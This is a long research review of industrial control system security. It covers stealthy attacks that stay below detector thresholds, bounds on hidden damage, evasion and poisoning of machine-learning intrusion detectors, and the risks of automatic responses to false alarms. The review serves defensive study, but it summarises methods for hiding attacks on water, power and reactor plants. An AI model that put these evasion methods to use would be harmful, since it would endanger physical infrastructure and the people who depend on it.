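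The researchers ran each attack 20 times with the attacker controlling only the pressure sensor and 20 times with the attacker controlling all three sensors. The detector missed the attacks, but the plant stayed safe at the chosen thresholds. These thresholds also gave no false alarms, so this plant did not have to accept false alarms to stay safe from these attacks. When they scaled the thresholds up, attacks could push the pressure past the limit, and the danger grew as the thresholds rose.

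This result covers only the pressure in a simplified reactor, not the liquid levels that caused most shutdowns in the fuller model. Cárdenas and colleagues attribute the result partly to the expert design of the reactor's controls, and warn that many large control systems lack this resilience.

### How much does the attacker need to know?

All of these experiments assume an attacker who knows the detector completely. Cárdenas and colleagues concede that such a powerful attacker may be unrealistic in some settings. In *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, a 2025 review of two decades of research, Anand, Nguyen and colleagues call the assumption "far from reality" but also the usual one. They defend it as a worst case. A plant that can withstand an attacker who knows everything can also withstand one with the same access and less knowledge.

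An attacker with an imperfect model of the plant causes residuals unintentionally, and has to stay far enough below the alarm threshold to leave room for them. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) finds that whether such an attack is detected depends on the noise in the system, the accuracy of the attacker's model, and the size and speed of the change. Noise makes the attack harder to detect because it hides small deviations.

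An attacker also needs to know more to evade CUSUM than to evade a stateless test. According to *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025), an attacker who knows the threshold of a chi-squared test, which checks the squared residuals at one moment, can stay below it. To evade CUSUM, the attacker must also know δ and the current sum. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) proposes changing the threshold randomly each period. An attacker who doesn't know the current threshold then has to stay below the lowest one or risk an alarm.

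Hijacking an actuator involves more guesswork than forging a sensor reading. In Urbina and colleagues' simulated power grid, the attacker could choose a false frequency reading exactly, but the effect of a false command also depended on how much electricity customers used in the next moment. The researchers assumed the attacker could predict this demand perfectly, which no real attacker can, so they probably overestimated the damage from hijacked actuators.

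Anand and colleagues describe how an analyst can account for imperfect knowledge of the plant by listing several possible versions of it, calculating the worst hidden damage for each, and weighting that damage by the version's probability. They also point out that an attack designed for a slightly wrong model of the plant leaves a visible residual. An operator with an accurate model can recognise the residual as a sign of an attack, but an operator with a poor model may attribute it to model error.

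The assumption can understate the damage, because the bounds nτ and τ + nδ apply only if moving the process produces a residual. An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can send the detector exactly the readings it predicts while driving the plant anywhere. The residual then contains only noise, so no threshold can distinguish the attack from normal operation.

Urbina and colleagues worked out which parts of the control loop must be trustworthy to detect an attack. If any two of the sensors, the actuators and the PLC are trustworthy, a detector can catch an attack on the third. Trustworthy sensors alone are enough to detect most attacks, although the physical properties of some plants let an attacker move the process without changing the readings. If only the PLC or only the actuators are trustworthy, an attack can stay completely hidden.

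Gaining that much control takes effort. Anand and colleagues report that in a standard 14-node model of a power network, hiding an attack on a generator perfectly would require an attacker to corrupt two to six additional actuators, depending on the generator.

A detector can also monitor the wrong part of the system. In another example from their review, seven water tanks are connected, and the detector measures the level in tank 1, but the operator's goal is to keep the level in tank 6 steady. A falsified command to the water supply moved tank 6 far from its target while keeping the detector's statistic for tank 1 below its threshold.

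*Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) distinguishes attacks that evade one type of detector, but that another type might catch, from attacks that no detector could find in the available commands and readings. Adding a different type of detector helps only against the first group. To find the second, a plant needs information that the attacker does not control.

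### Bounds that engineers can calculate in advance

A plant's owner cannot try out every stealthy attack, so recent work calculates the worst one from a model. Anand and colleagues define it as the attack that causes the greatest loss of performance while the detector's statistic stays at or below τ. Their formulation is close to the impact metric of Urbina and colleagues. For some processes, a hidden attack can do unlimited damage in the model. In a real plant, the damage would continue until a tank overflowed or a safety system activated.

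*Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an attacker forges all the sensor readings, the damage possible without an alarm is finite only if the process settles by itself after a disturbance. The tank in the earlier example does not settle, because it only collects the difference between inflow and outflow, so the hidden errors kept adding up. Suppose instead that the outflow increased with the level, so that a tenth of the gap disappeared every second. Under the stateless test, the gap would stop growing at 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1 m, and the tank would never overflow.

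For a process that does settle, Stafström and colleagues calculate how far the controller's estimate of the process can be from the truth. The bound has two parts:

largest hidden error = (effect of ordinary disturbances) + (a constant) × (alarm threshold)

The paper's numerical example uses no physical units and sets the threshold at 1.72, the level that guarantees no false alarms. The upper bound on the estimation error during an attack is then about 4.99 + 8.36 × 1.72 ≈ 19.4, compared with 1.22 without an attack. Even with a threshold of zero, the bound would be 4.99, because forged readings don't correct the estimate as real ones would.

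The difference matters for a safety filter, a program that changes any command that would take the process past a limit. The filter must leave a margin for errors in the estimate. In the simulation, a filter with a margin based on 1.22 kept the process safe in normal operation, but a stealthy attack steered it into the unsafe region. With a margin based on the larger bound, the process stayed safe in both cases. The wider margin keeps the process further from its limit, which may reduce performance.

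Lowering the threshold linearly reduces the bound on the damage a hidden attack can do, but eventually causes false alarms. Stafström and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated systems. In many of them, setting the threshold at 75% of the level that rules out false alarms did not noticeably increase false alarms, so some plants may be able to limit hidden attacks with few extra false alarms. The calculations use linear models, which may be inaccurate once an attack has pushed a plant far from normal operation.

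Other researchers use such bounds to design the controller or detector. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) calculates the set of states a stealthy attack could reach and adjusts the controller to shrink this set. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) tunes the detector to minimise the damage from attacks it misses, whereas earlier detectors were designed to make as many attacks as possible detectable.

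A bound on the damage a stealthy attack can do can also be used to warn operators. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) calculates how soon such an attack, if one were under way, could bring the process to an unsafe state. Operators get a low-level warning while there is still time for preventive steps and a high-level one when only drastic action would be fast enough. The warnings are based on how close the plant is to an unsafe state, so they do not depend on detecting the attack.

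A hidden attack can also be expensive without crossing any safety limit. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025) simulated false data in a standard model of a water network. Random falsification disrupted the network most but would have been easy to detect, while attacks that kept the readings physically plausible caused smaller increases in pumping costs. The study gives the example of a large city that spends $200,000 a day on pumping, where a lasting 5% increase would add $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year.

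## Does fooling a machine-learning detector lead to physical harm?

The stealthy attacks in the previous section stay below a threshold that an engineer set, so the engineer can calculate their maximum effect. This is harder with a learned detector, because it separates normal operation from intrusion along a boundary derived from training data, and that boundary can have gaps nobody knows about. Attackers can exploit such a detector by evasion, which means altering its inputs while it runs so that it labels an attack normal, or by poisoning, which means corrupting its training data so that the boundary is already wrong when the attack begins.

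Most research on these attacks reports success as a fall in recall, or detection rate. Recall is calculated from the labels the detector assigns, so a fall in recall does not show whether the attack changed the physical process.

### Fooling the detector can spoil the attack

Fooling the detector in a water plant is not enough to cause physical harm, because the attacker also has to make water flow where it shouldn't. By contrast, someone who alters a photograph to fool an image classifier has succeeded as soon as the label changes.

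Suppose the water tank from the earlier sections is filling by 6 mm a second, and an attacker controls its level sensor. To make the tank overflow, the attacker has to keep the reported level below 0.8 m, where the PLC closes the inlet. A frozen reading of 0.6 m would do this, but a learned detector may flag it because the level isn't rising while the inlet is open. The attacker can avoid this by making the reported level rise by 6 mm a second. But if the true level was also 0.6 m at the start, the false reading now matches the true one, and after 33 seconds the PLC reads 0.8 m and closes the inlet. The attack has evaded the detector without affecting the tank.

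In symbols, if x is the set of readings during an attack and f is the detector, an evading attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) = normal

For an industrial attacker to succeed, the plant must also keep moving towards its limit when the controller receives x + δ instead of x.

How hard it is to cause physical harm while fooling the detector depends on where the attacker alters the readings. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) distinguish between altering them inside the control loop and altering them between the controller and the detector. False readings inside the loop reach both the controller and the detector, so the same values must mislead both. False readings inserted between the two reach only the detector. They can hide an attack but cannot change the physical process, so the attacker needs another way to cause damage, such as a hijacked valve. However,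 the attacker can then send any readings the detector will accept without interfering with the attack.

False readings also have to be consistent with the genuine ones. When a pump starts, the flow in its pipe and the level in the next tank should change together, so an attacker who controls only the flow sensor has to send false flow readings that match the genuine level readings.

### Early studies

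*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) tested whether attackers could fool detectors that learn to reconstruct normal readings and raise an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. On data from an experimental water distribution plant, an attacker who altered 4 of 82 sensors cut the detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12. Replaying old readings often made an attack easier to detect than leaving it undisguised. On a simulated water network, this happened when the attacker replayed readings for only some of the sensors, because the old readings no longer matched the genuine ones.

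Zizzo and colleagues (2020) attacked a neural network that monitored water treatment data. They could hide real attacks by altering an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors, according to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026). Anthi and colleagues (2021) attacked two tree-based classifiers on power-grid data. Kravchik and colleagues (2021) studied poisoning attacks on neural detectors that keep retraining on new data from the plant. Such a detector may gradually learn to accept an attacker's false readings as normal.

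Erba and Tippenhauer's study also showed that some detectors had learned little about the physical process. Three of the four published detectors they tested accepted false readings that broke the physical rules of the plant. In some cases, a constant value reduced recall to zero. A person could have seen that these readings were false, so an attack that fooled the detector might not have fooled the operator.

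### Altered sensor readings

Newer studies test more detectors and usually give the attacker less knowledge. The broadest comparison is *FEVA-ICS*, a benchmark by Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues that runs the same evasion attacks against 14 detectors. *FEVA-ICS* tests ten of them on an 11-day recording from the Secure Water Treatment plant (SWaT), a small working plant in Singapore that researchers use for security tests, and the other four on data from a simulated water distribution network.

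The simulated attacker could change sensor readings on their way to the PLCs but could not change the recorded states of pumps and valves. The attacker did not know what kind of model the detector used, but could see whether an altered set of readings raised an alarm. The altered readings stayed within each sensor's valid range, and related readings changed together, so that the result looked physically plausible.

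The benchmark's own attack cut recall to zero or almost zero in 10 of the 14 detectors. A random forest's recall fell from 0.98 to 0, and a convolutional neural network's fell from 0.99 to 0. One detector kept a recall of 1, but only because it labelled every sample an attack, so its accuracy was 12%, the share of attack samples in the recording. A neural network that smoothed its input data kept a recall of 0.98, but only about 27% of its alarms were genuine.

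The attacker in the benchmark also altered normal readings to cause false alarms. Accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero for eight detectors, which means they mistook almost all attacks for normal operation and almost all normal operation for attacks. In a real plant, an engineer would probably notice a detector that raised alarms all day but none during an attack, so an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have to choose between concealing attacks and causing false alarms.

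How realistic the results are depends partly on whether an attacker could watch the detector respond. Erba and colleagues did not allow this in their experiments, because each trial in a real plant might raise the alarm. An attacker could instead practise on a copy of the detector. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by designing altered readings to fool one detector and trying them on another. The success rate ranged from 12% to 96% across four pairings, and was lowest when one detector judged a sequence of readings and the other judged single moments.

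The benchmark uses recorded plant data, so it cannot show how the altered readings would have affected the water. Since the attacker sits between the sensors and the PLCs, the PLCs would also receive the altered readings and might open or close valves in response. In the recording, the valves move as they originally did, regardless of any changes to the readings. The attacks are also computed by finding the smallest change that flips the detector's label, without accounting for the state of the plant. Ghosh and colleagues therefore infer that their attacks could have physical consequences, but do not measure any.

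Altered readings can also serve as training examples for a stronger detector. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, assumed full knowledge of a neural network and used it to generate 112,480 altered samples from the SWaT attack data. Training three tree-based classifiers on these samples and recordings of normal operation gave 95% accuracy on the original attack data.

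That figure is less impressive than it looks, because about 88% of the test samples were normal and a classifier that never raised an alarm would have been 88% accurate. The altered training samples also came from the same 36 attacks that appeared in the test. In the FEVA-ICS benchmark, similar training had mixed results. Under attack, a decision tree's recall fell to 0 without the training and from 0.59 to 0.37 with it. The recall of a simple probability-based classifier fell from 0.85 to 0 either way.

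### Altered network traffic

An attacker who controls one computer on the network can change the messages it sends, but usually can't edit the measurements a detector calculates from them. Galli, Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues worked under this restriction in *Evading ML Network Intrusion Detection Systems for Modbus TCP with Problem-Space Perturbations*. Modbus TCP is a widely used industrial protocol with no built-in way to check who sent a message. The researchers took recorded attack traffic from a simulated electrical substation and changed the timing of the attacker's messages, their size, or both, while keeping the messages valid and in their original order.

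The attacker controlled a device outside the industrial network, an operator screen inside it, or a field device. The attacker knew that a machine-learning detector was watching, but did not know its settings and could not see its output. The tests covered 45 cases, combining three classifiers, three attacker positions and five ways of changing the traffic. In 31 of them, the detector found fewer than half of the attack samples. Before the changes, it had found between 78% and 100%.

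The average hides large differences between attacker positions:

| Attacker's position | Recall before | Timing changed | Size changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside device | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0–0.52 | 0–0.25 |
| Operator screen | 0.78–0.84 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.36–0.79 | 0.20–0.82 |
| Field device | 0.91–0.95 | 0–0.26 | 0–0.41 | 0.27–0.62 |

Changing the timing had almost no effect when the attack came from outside the network, where Galli and colleagues think ordinary delays already make traffic irregular. When the attack came from a field device, changing the timing could hide it completely from the detector. Making both changes sometimes worked less well than changing the timing alone. When an attacker who controlled the operator screen made both, recall for two of the classifiers stayed close to its original value.

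No physical process was connected to the simulated network. The researchers argue that the attacks would still work because the altered messages are valid and carry the same instructions, but a delayed instruction may have a different effect if the process has changed in the meantime. The attack samples included network scans, request floods and false data, all under a single "malicious" label. Missing a scan therefore lowers recall as much as missing a false reading, although a scan by itself does not affect the process.

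Ennaji and colleagues assumed an even more limited attacker, which could change only the timing of its own messages and never contacted the detector or built a model of it. The attack exploits how many detectors group traffic into fixed time windows before classifying it. Shifting some messages into a neighbouring window changes the classifier's input for both windows.

The team tested this on two recorded datasets of industrial internet traffic, with three classifiers and 14 kinds of attack. They measured the share of previously detected windows that the classifier no longer flagged. With shifts of up to one second, this share was practically zero for denial-of-service traffic in one dataset. It was between 79% and 96% in the other, where the denial-of-service traffic was slow and sparse. Some of those windows went unflagged because the shifts had emptied them completely, so there was no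 traffic left to classify.

Larger shifts hid more attacks from the classifier but were easier to catch by checking for suspicious timing. In a test on one kind of attack, 84% of the altered traffic passed all four timing checks at the smallest shift, but only 34% did at the largest. If a plant ran such checks alongside its classifier, an attacker would have to trade off evading one against evading the other.

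Ennaji and colleagues did not measure physical outcomes either. Several of the attacks in their data, such as password guessing and ransomware, act on computers. Failing to detect these attacks does not directly change the state of physical equipment such as valves, but the attacks can enable later physical damage or force a plant to stop.

The effect of the one-second allowance also depends on the plant. A control message that came a second late would hardly affect the simulated reactor from the earlier sections. In a digital substation, where a breaker may have to open within milliseconds, a late trip command could itself cause damage, and a delayed false command might arrive too late to matter.

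### Corrupted training data

A poisoned detector can fail even if no one alters the traffic or readings on the day of the attack. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 detectors on SWaT data that was supposed to show only normal operation. They contaminated that data by adding random samples of recorded attacks, adding the attack samples most similar to normal operation, or adding noise to normal samples. The attacker could change up to 10% of the training data but had no access to the data used to set the alarm threshold or to run the final test.

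An engineer who exports a month of plant records and overlooks an incident can put attack data in the training set by accident, so this does not require a skilled intruder.

The researchers used the F1-score, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are genuine. A score of 1 is perfect. Random attack samples equal to 1% of the training data had these effects:

| Detector | F1 with clean training data | F1 with 1% contamination |
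|---|---|---|
| Recurrent neural network | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local density comparison | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Angles between neighbouring samples | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.34 |

One percent of the full training set is about 2,800 samples. At one sample a second, that equals 46 minutes of attack data in 77 hours of normal operation.

Three of these detectors compare a new reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data. Once that data contains a few attack samples, a later attack of the same kind has close neighbours and looks normal. Detectors that summarise the training data as a whole were much less affected, because a few thousand samples barely change the summary. Four of these lost at most 0.068 in F1 under any contamination method. Adding noise to normal samples had little effect on any detector at the one noise level the team tried.

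When trained on clean data, the steadier detectors missed between 29% and 42% of attack samples, compared with 14% to 23% for the four whose performance collapsed. A plant's owner therefore has to decide whether a careful attack on the training records is a greater risk than an ordinary attack that the steadier detector misses.

Ozbek and colleagues did not measure physical harm. Poisoning is a step further from physical harm than evasion, because poisoning the detector does not change how the plant runs. Damage requires a separate attack on the process that resembles something the detector learned to accept.

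### An attacker trained to disrupt the process

*Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) measured evasion and physical disruption together. In its testbed, an industrial PLC controls the pumping of liquids from two reservoirs into a mixing tank. The attacker was on the network between the PLC and the field equipment and could delay control messages. A late message can leave a valve open slightly too long and change the mixture.

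The attacker was a pair of programs, one choosing when to interfere and the other choosing which messages to delay. Both learned by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a higher reward. The reward covered both of the industrial attacker's goals:

reward = α × (disruption of the process) + β × (1 − exposure)

Exposure measures how likely the defenders are to notice. Raising α favours damage, and raising β favours stealth. The researchers trained the programs in simulation, then tested them on the physical equipment against five neural-network detectors.

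The study compared a patient strategy, which kept each disturbance small, with an aggressive one that sought a larger immediate effect. The detector's recall depended strongly on what the attacker knew. Against messages delayed at random, recall had ranged from 0.84 to 0.99. The patient attacker reduced it to about 0.70 with no knowledge of the detector, to between 0.28 and 0.37 with partial knowledge, and to 0.001 or less with complete knowledge. Because the random delays were a cruder attack, the drop reflects both learning to hide and switching to smaller disturbances.

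The figure of 0.70 makes the detectors look better than they were. Their precision against the same attacks was about 0.51, so roughly half of their alarms were false. An operator would have had little reason to believe any particular alarm.

Over 100 runs, the patient strategy caused an average error of 3% in the targets that the controller was trying to hold, and the aggressive strategy caused an error of 9%. The detector's recall was almost the same for both strategies when the attacker knew nothing about the detector (about 0.70) and when the attacker knew everything (close to zero). It differed clearly only when the attacker had partial knowledge. The paper gives the process errors by strategy and not by level of knowledge, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that two attacks with nearly the same recall can differ threefold in their effect on the product.

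The choice of α and β produced a similar pattern. In trials with the patient strategy, the researchers increased α from 0.40 to 0.70 and reduced β to match. Average recall across the detectors stayed between 12% and 16%, but the physical effects roughly doubled. Throughput loss rose from 2.6% to 5.6%, and the increase in actuator cycles, which wear out valves and pumps, rose from 4.9% to 10.8%.

These effects are poorer product quality and faster wear. The measurements do not show a tank overflowing or a process crossing a safety limit. A 3% error may be harmless in a cleaning fluid but unacceptable in a medicine. Pasikhani and colleagues expect their method to work best in blending, dosing and filtration, where stored liquid and ordinary variation hide small delays. They expect more difficulty in machinery with tight timing, where a delay of a few milliseconds may be noticeable.

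### How many studies included a running process?

One of the six studies from 2025 and 2026 described here measured the effect of its attack on a running process. The other five used recorded or simulated data that could not change in response to the attack.

| Study | Tested on | What the attacker controlled | Physical outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Recorded data from a water plant and data from a simulated network | Sensor readings | Inferred |
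| Mustafa and colleagues | Recorded data from a water plant | Plant data, with full knowledge of the model | Inferred |
| Galli and colleagues | Traffic from a simulated substation | Timing and size of its own messages | Inferred |
| Ennaji and colleagues | Two sets of recorded traffic | Timing of its own messages | Inferred |
| Ozbek and colleagues | Recorded data from a water plant | Part of the training data | Inferred |
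| Pasikhani and colleagues | Working liquid-mixing testbed | Delays to control messages | Measured: 3% or 9% error |

Six studies are a small sample, and three use the same recording of the same plant, so the share could differ in the wider literature. Recordings are popular because they are free, let researchers compare detectors on identical data, and avoid the risk of damaging equipment.

A study can attack a running process without measuring damage. In their early work, Erba and colleagues also tried their method live on a water distribution testbed, making five real changes to its actuators that lasted from 1 to 22 minutes. The detector caught four of the five when the researchers left its readings unaltered, and none when they altered them. The experiment moved real water, but the researchers recorded only whether the detector raised an alarm. The altered readings went to the detector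 and not to the controller, so the disguise could not interfere with the attack.

### How well does a fall in recall predict damage?

An attack that evades detection does not always have a physical effect. At a 2016 hackfest, teams attacked a water testbed monitored by detectors, and 8 of the 18 attacks went undetected. Six of those eight caused no anomaly in the process. The defence's failure rate was therefore 44% if every missed attack is counted, but 11% (2 of 18) if only missed attacks with a visible effect on the process are counted.

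Eighteen attacks are too few to give a reliable rate for other plants. But a detector that watches the process is generally more likely to miss harmless attacks than harmful ones, because an attack that leaves the process unchanged gives it nothing to detect. A detector can also catch every attack but raise its alarms too late to prevent harm.

The chance that an attempted attack causes damage is the product of three probabilities:

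P(damage) = P(the attack can push the process past a limit) × P(the detector misses it or is too late, if it can) × P(nothing else stops it, if both are true)

Studies of evasion and poisoning estimate something close to the middle term, the chance that the detector misses an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of attacks could push a process past its limit and that operators and safety systems would fail to stop 10% of those. With a recall of 0.98 and prompt alarms, the chance that an attack causes damage is 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. If evasion reduces recall to zero, the chance rises to 0.2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 1 in 50. Damage is then 50 times as likely, although 49 out of 50 attacks still cause none.

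Even the factor of 50 holds only if someone acts on every alarm. The fall in recall removes the plant's main protection if the plant relies on the detector to close a valve, but it changes nothing in the short term if the detector only writes to a log that nobody reads until the following week.

Recall averaged over a dataset may also be a poor estimate of the middle term, because it counts attacks that could never have caused damage. A detector could lose half its recall on network scans and keep all of it on false pressure readings, or the other way round. The average would look the same in both cases, but the second would be more dangerous for people near the reactor.

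A large fall in recall is therefore good evidence that a plant should not depend on that detector alone, but it is a poor guide to how likely or how large the damage would be. To estimate those, researchers would have to let the evading attacker act on a running or simulated process and record how far the process moves before an alarm, as Urbina and colleagues did for residual-based detectors. Pasikhani and colleagues came closest to doing this for machine-learning detectors. They found that the attack with three times the effect on the process was often no easier to detect.

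## What happens to the plant when a false alarm triggers an automatic response?

When a false alarm triggers an automatic response, that response interferes with a process that was running normally. If a person reads each alarm first, a false one takes only a few minutes of work.

*Awareness and Reaction Strategies for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Cazorla, Alcaraz and Lopez, 2015) notes that an immediate automatic reaction can stop a failure from spreading to connected systems, but a wrong one can be catastrophic. It also requires that a response cost less than the attack it counters. When the alarm is false there is no attack, so any response with a cost breaks this rule.

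Whether a wrong response does physical harm depends largely on time. If someone reverses the response before the process reaches a limit, the process is safe.

### Blocking a command

Suppose the water in the tank from the earlier sections is rising 6 mm a second. At 0.8 m the PLC sends the command to close the inlet, but a detector in the path of the message wrongly blocks it. The inlet stays open, and the water rises the remaining 0.3 m to the rim in 50 seconds.

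The effect of a false alarm depends mostly on how long the block lasts. If the PLC repeats the command every second and the detector blocks only one message, the mistake adds 6 mm of water. If the detector blocks everything from the PLC until a person clears the alarm, that person has 50 seconds to do so.

A block can also cause trouble after it ends. While the block keeps a proportional-integral controller's commands from reaching the valve, the controller's sum of past errors keeps growing. Once the block ends, the controller moves the valve much further than necessary, and the process overshoots. Engineers call this integral windup. The usual protection stops the sum from growing when the valve reaches the end of its travel, but it may not help if the controller's calculations treat a stationary valve as moving.

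Unusual traffic can also make control equipment malfunction. In August 2006, a reactor at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama shut down after two water pumps failed. The pumps' controllers had locked up under a flood of data on the plant's internal network, as Krebs reported in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (2008). The problem was too much traffic rather than too little, but the reactor stopped without anyone sending a false command.

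### Replacing a reading with an estimate

Cárdenas and colleagues tested a gentler response on their simulated chemical reactor. When the CUSUM total S for a sensor passes its threshold τ, the system stops using that sensor's reading y and gives the controller the model's estimate ŷ:

value sent to the controller = y(k) if S(k) ≤ τ, or ŷ(k) if S(k) > τ

The automatic response worked well against real attacks. When the pressure sensor reported half the true pressure, the response kept the reactor pressure below the 3,000 kPa limit. Without a response, the pressure had reached that limit. The researchers got similar results for every attack the detector could detect.

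The researchers were more concerned about false alarms, so they ran the plant 1,000 times without any attack, for 40 simulated hours each time. Their original thresholds produced no false alarms, so they cut all three to a tenth and repeated the runs.

| Sensor with false alarms | False alarms | Average pressure (kPa) | Standard deviation (kPa) | Peak pressure (kPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original thresholds) | 0 | 2,700 | 14.7 | 2,757 |
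| Product flow | 61 | 2,710 | 30.4 | 2,779 |
| Pressure | 106 | 2,705 | 18.7 | 2,794 |
| Share of reactant A in the purged gas | 53 | 2,706 | 20.9 | 2,776 |

The paper's text gives the highest pressure as 2,779 kPa, but its results table lists 2,794 kPa. Even the higher figure is only 37 kPa above the peak without false alarms and is 206 kPa below the limit.

None of the 220 false alarms in the table led to an unsafe pressure. That count alone would not rule out unsafe pressures in as many as one in 70 false alarms. The pressures themselves are more reassuring, because even in the row with the largest spread, the limit is more than nine standard deviations above the average.

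### Why the estimate was good enough

Once an estimate replaces a sensor, the controller regulates the model's version of that variable. The true value can drift away from the estimate, and the controller has no way to notice. If the model is wrong by an average of m per second, always in the same direction, the process reaches its limit after roughly

time to the limit = (distance to the limit) / m

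Both parts of this formula were favorable for the reactor. The researchers had fitted a linear model to the reactor's normal operating state, and the plant stayed close to that state, so m was small. The reactor also changes slowly, so even a noticeable error took hours to have a significant effect.

The tank has less margin for error. It has 0.3 m to spare above the level where the inlet closes. If the model underestimates the net inflow by 0.1 mm a second, the tank overflows after 50 minutes. To leave an operator two hours, the error would have to stay below about 0.04 mm a second (0.3 m / 7,200 s), which is 0.7% of the rate at which the tank fills.

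An estimate can also be wrong because the plant has left its normal state. A linear model fitted to steady production may predict badly during a start-up or a change of product. The alarm may also come from a real change, such as a leak. The model's estimate does not account for the leak, and the automatic response discards the sensor that detected it.

A false alarm may prolong itself. The detector keeps comparing the sensor's readings with the model while the controller follows the model. If the plant drifts, the genuine readings diverge further from the model, the CUSUM total stays high, and the system keeps rejecting a healthy sensor.

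Cárdenas and colleagues present the method as a stopgap until a person investigates. They also say that it may not suit every process.

### Resetting a device

A reset can remove an intruder from a computer, but the computer stops working while it restarts. If the tank's PLC restarts just as the level reaches 0.8 m, and the inlet valve holds its last position, the PLC must be running again within 50 seconds to keep the tank from overflowing. A valve that closes when it loses its signal would prevent the overflow, but would interrupt the supply if the restart took long enough.

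Resetting an operator's computer leaves the PLC running, so the process usually continues. But if something else goes wrong during the reset, the operators can't intervene. In June 1999, a petrol pipeline ruptured near Bellingham in Washington State, killing two children and an 18-year-old. Krebs reports that a computer failure just beforehand had locked out the control room and kept technicians from relieving the pressure. An automatic reset at the wrong moment could have the same effect, although no security system caused the Bellingham failure.

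### An agent that learns when to reset

In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained a software agent to make these decisions. They used software containers to build a replica of a small plant with three supervisory computers (two operator screens and an engineering workstation), two PLCs and two simulated water tanks. The attacker starts in the office network. To tamper with a tank, the attacker must first find, scan and break into one of the supervisory computers, then learn how it controls the PLCs.

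Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six packet counts: one for traffic between the parts of the network, three for traffic between each supervisory computer and the office network, and two for traffic between each PLC and the supervisory computers. It never receives a water level. It can choose to reset one computer, one tank process, everything, or nothing. A reset reboots the target and changes its passwords and network address.

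The agent learns by reinforcement learning to keep its total cost low. These are the costs that Le and Stadler chose:

| Situation or action | Cost |
|---|---|
| The attacker has scanned a computer | 0.2 per period |
| The attacker has broken into a computer | 1.5 per period |
| The attacker has learned to control the PLCs from a computer | 3.5 per period |
| The attacker has corrupted a tank process | 10 per period |
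| The agent resets a computer | 2 |
| The agent resets a tank process | 3 |
| The agent resets everything | 12 |

These values make the defender quick to act. Le and Stadler also tested a simple rule that resets a tank when the expected penalty for corruption exceeds the penalty for a reset. If p is the probability that the attacker has corrupted the tank, the rule triggers a reset when 10p > 3, which means p is above 30%. Just above that threshold, the tank is still more than twice as likely to be healthy as corrupted.

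To teach the agent what an attack looks like, Le and Stadler recorded traffic from the replica for 40,000 periods, or 14 days. They estimate that learning how the traffic depends on every combination of plant state and defensive action would require about 100 million measurements, which at 30 seconds each is roughly 95 years of recording. So they simplified the problem by assuming that the packet counts depend only on what the attacker is doing.

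A model that leaves out the agent's own actions could cause false alarms. When the agent resets a PLC, the operator screens have to get its new address and reconnect. This probably changes the network traffic, and the model may flag the change as an attack.

Le and Stadler compared three versions of the agent with a baseline that was given the true state of the plant and every action of the attacker. The best version keeps 500 guesses about how far the attacker has got and updates them every period. They tested it on the replica in 20 runs of 50 minutes against each of three types of attacker: one that headed straight for the tanks, one that explored the network first, and one that avoided recently reset equipment. Its total cost was close to the baseline's against all three. It also beat the simple rule in simulation.

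That is impressive for an agent that sees only six packet counts. However, the best version updates its guesses using a model of how its attacker behaves (Pogorelec, 2026, *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*), and a real plant would not have an accurate model.

The results also don't show how often false alarms would make the agent reset a healthy tank during months of normal operation, because every test run included an attacker. The total cost combines unnecessary resets with damage from the attack, so a low total doesn't show how many resets were unnecessary.

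In the model, resetting a tank process carries a penalty of 3 whether the tank is half empty or about to overflow. The model represents a tank process only as normal or corrupted and assumes that a reset takes effect at once. The agent therefore cannot learn that a reset is dangerous at some moments. Le and Stadler state that their work does not yet consider operational safety, which would restrict what the agent may do. They plan to add safety constraints when they test the method on an industrial testbed.

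### Shutting down

Shutting down the tank means closing the inlet and stopping the pump. The water stays in the tank, and the main harm is that customers may run out of water. Other processes are harder to stop safely. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction ends, so a stopped reactor still needs working pumps and valves.

Monitoring software caused such a shutdown on 7 March 2008 at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. According to Krebs, an engineer updated a computer on the plant's business network that monitored chemical and diagnostic data from a control system. The engineer did not know that the update was designed to synchronize the data on the two systems. When the computer rebooted, it reset the data on the control system as well. The safety systems registered the missing data as a drop in the cooling water and shut down Unit 2 for 48 hours.

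The plant's notice in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) differs in describing a real loss of water. The water supply to the reactor failed, and the level fell to about 60 inches below the instrument's zero mark. The top of the fuel is about 150 inches below that mark. Two backup systems started automatically and restored the level. The flow from one oscillated until operators switched it to manual control.

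The plant filed this notice the same day, while still investigating the cause. The two accounts would be compatible if the missing data led the control system to cut off the water, but that explanation isn't in either account.

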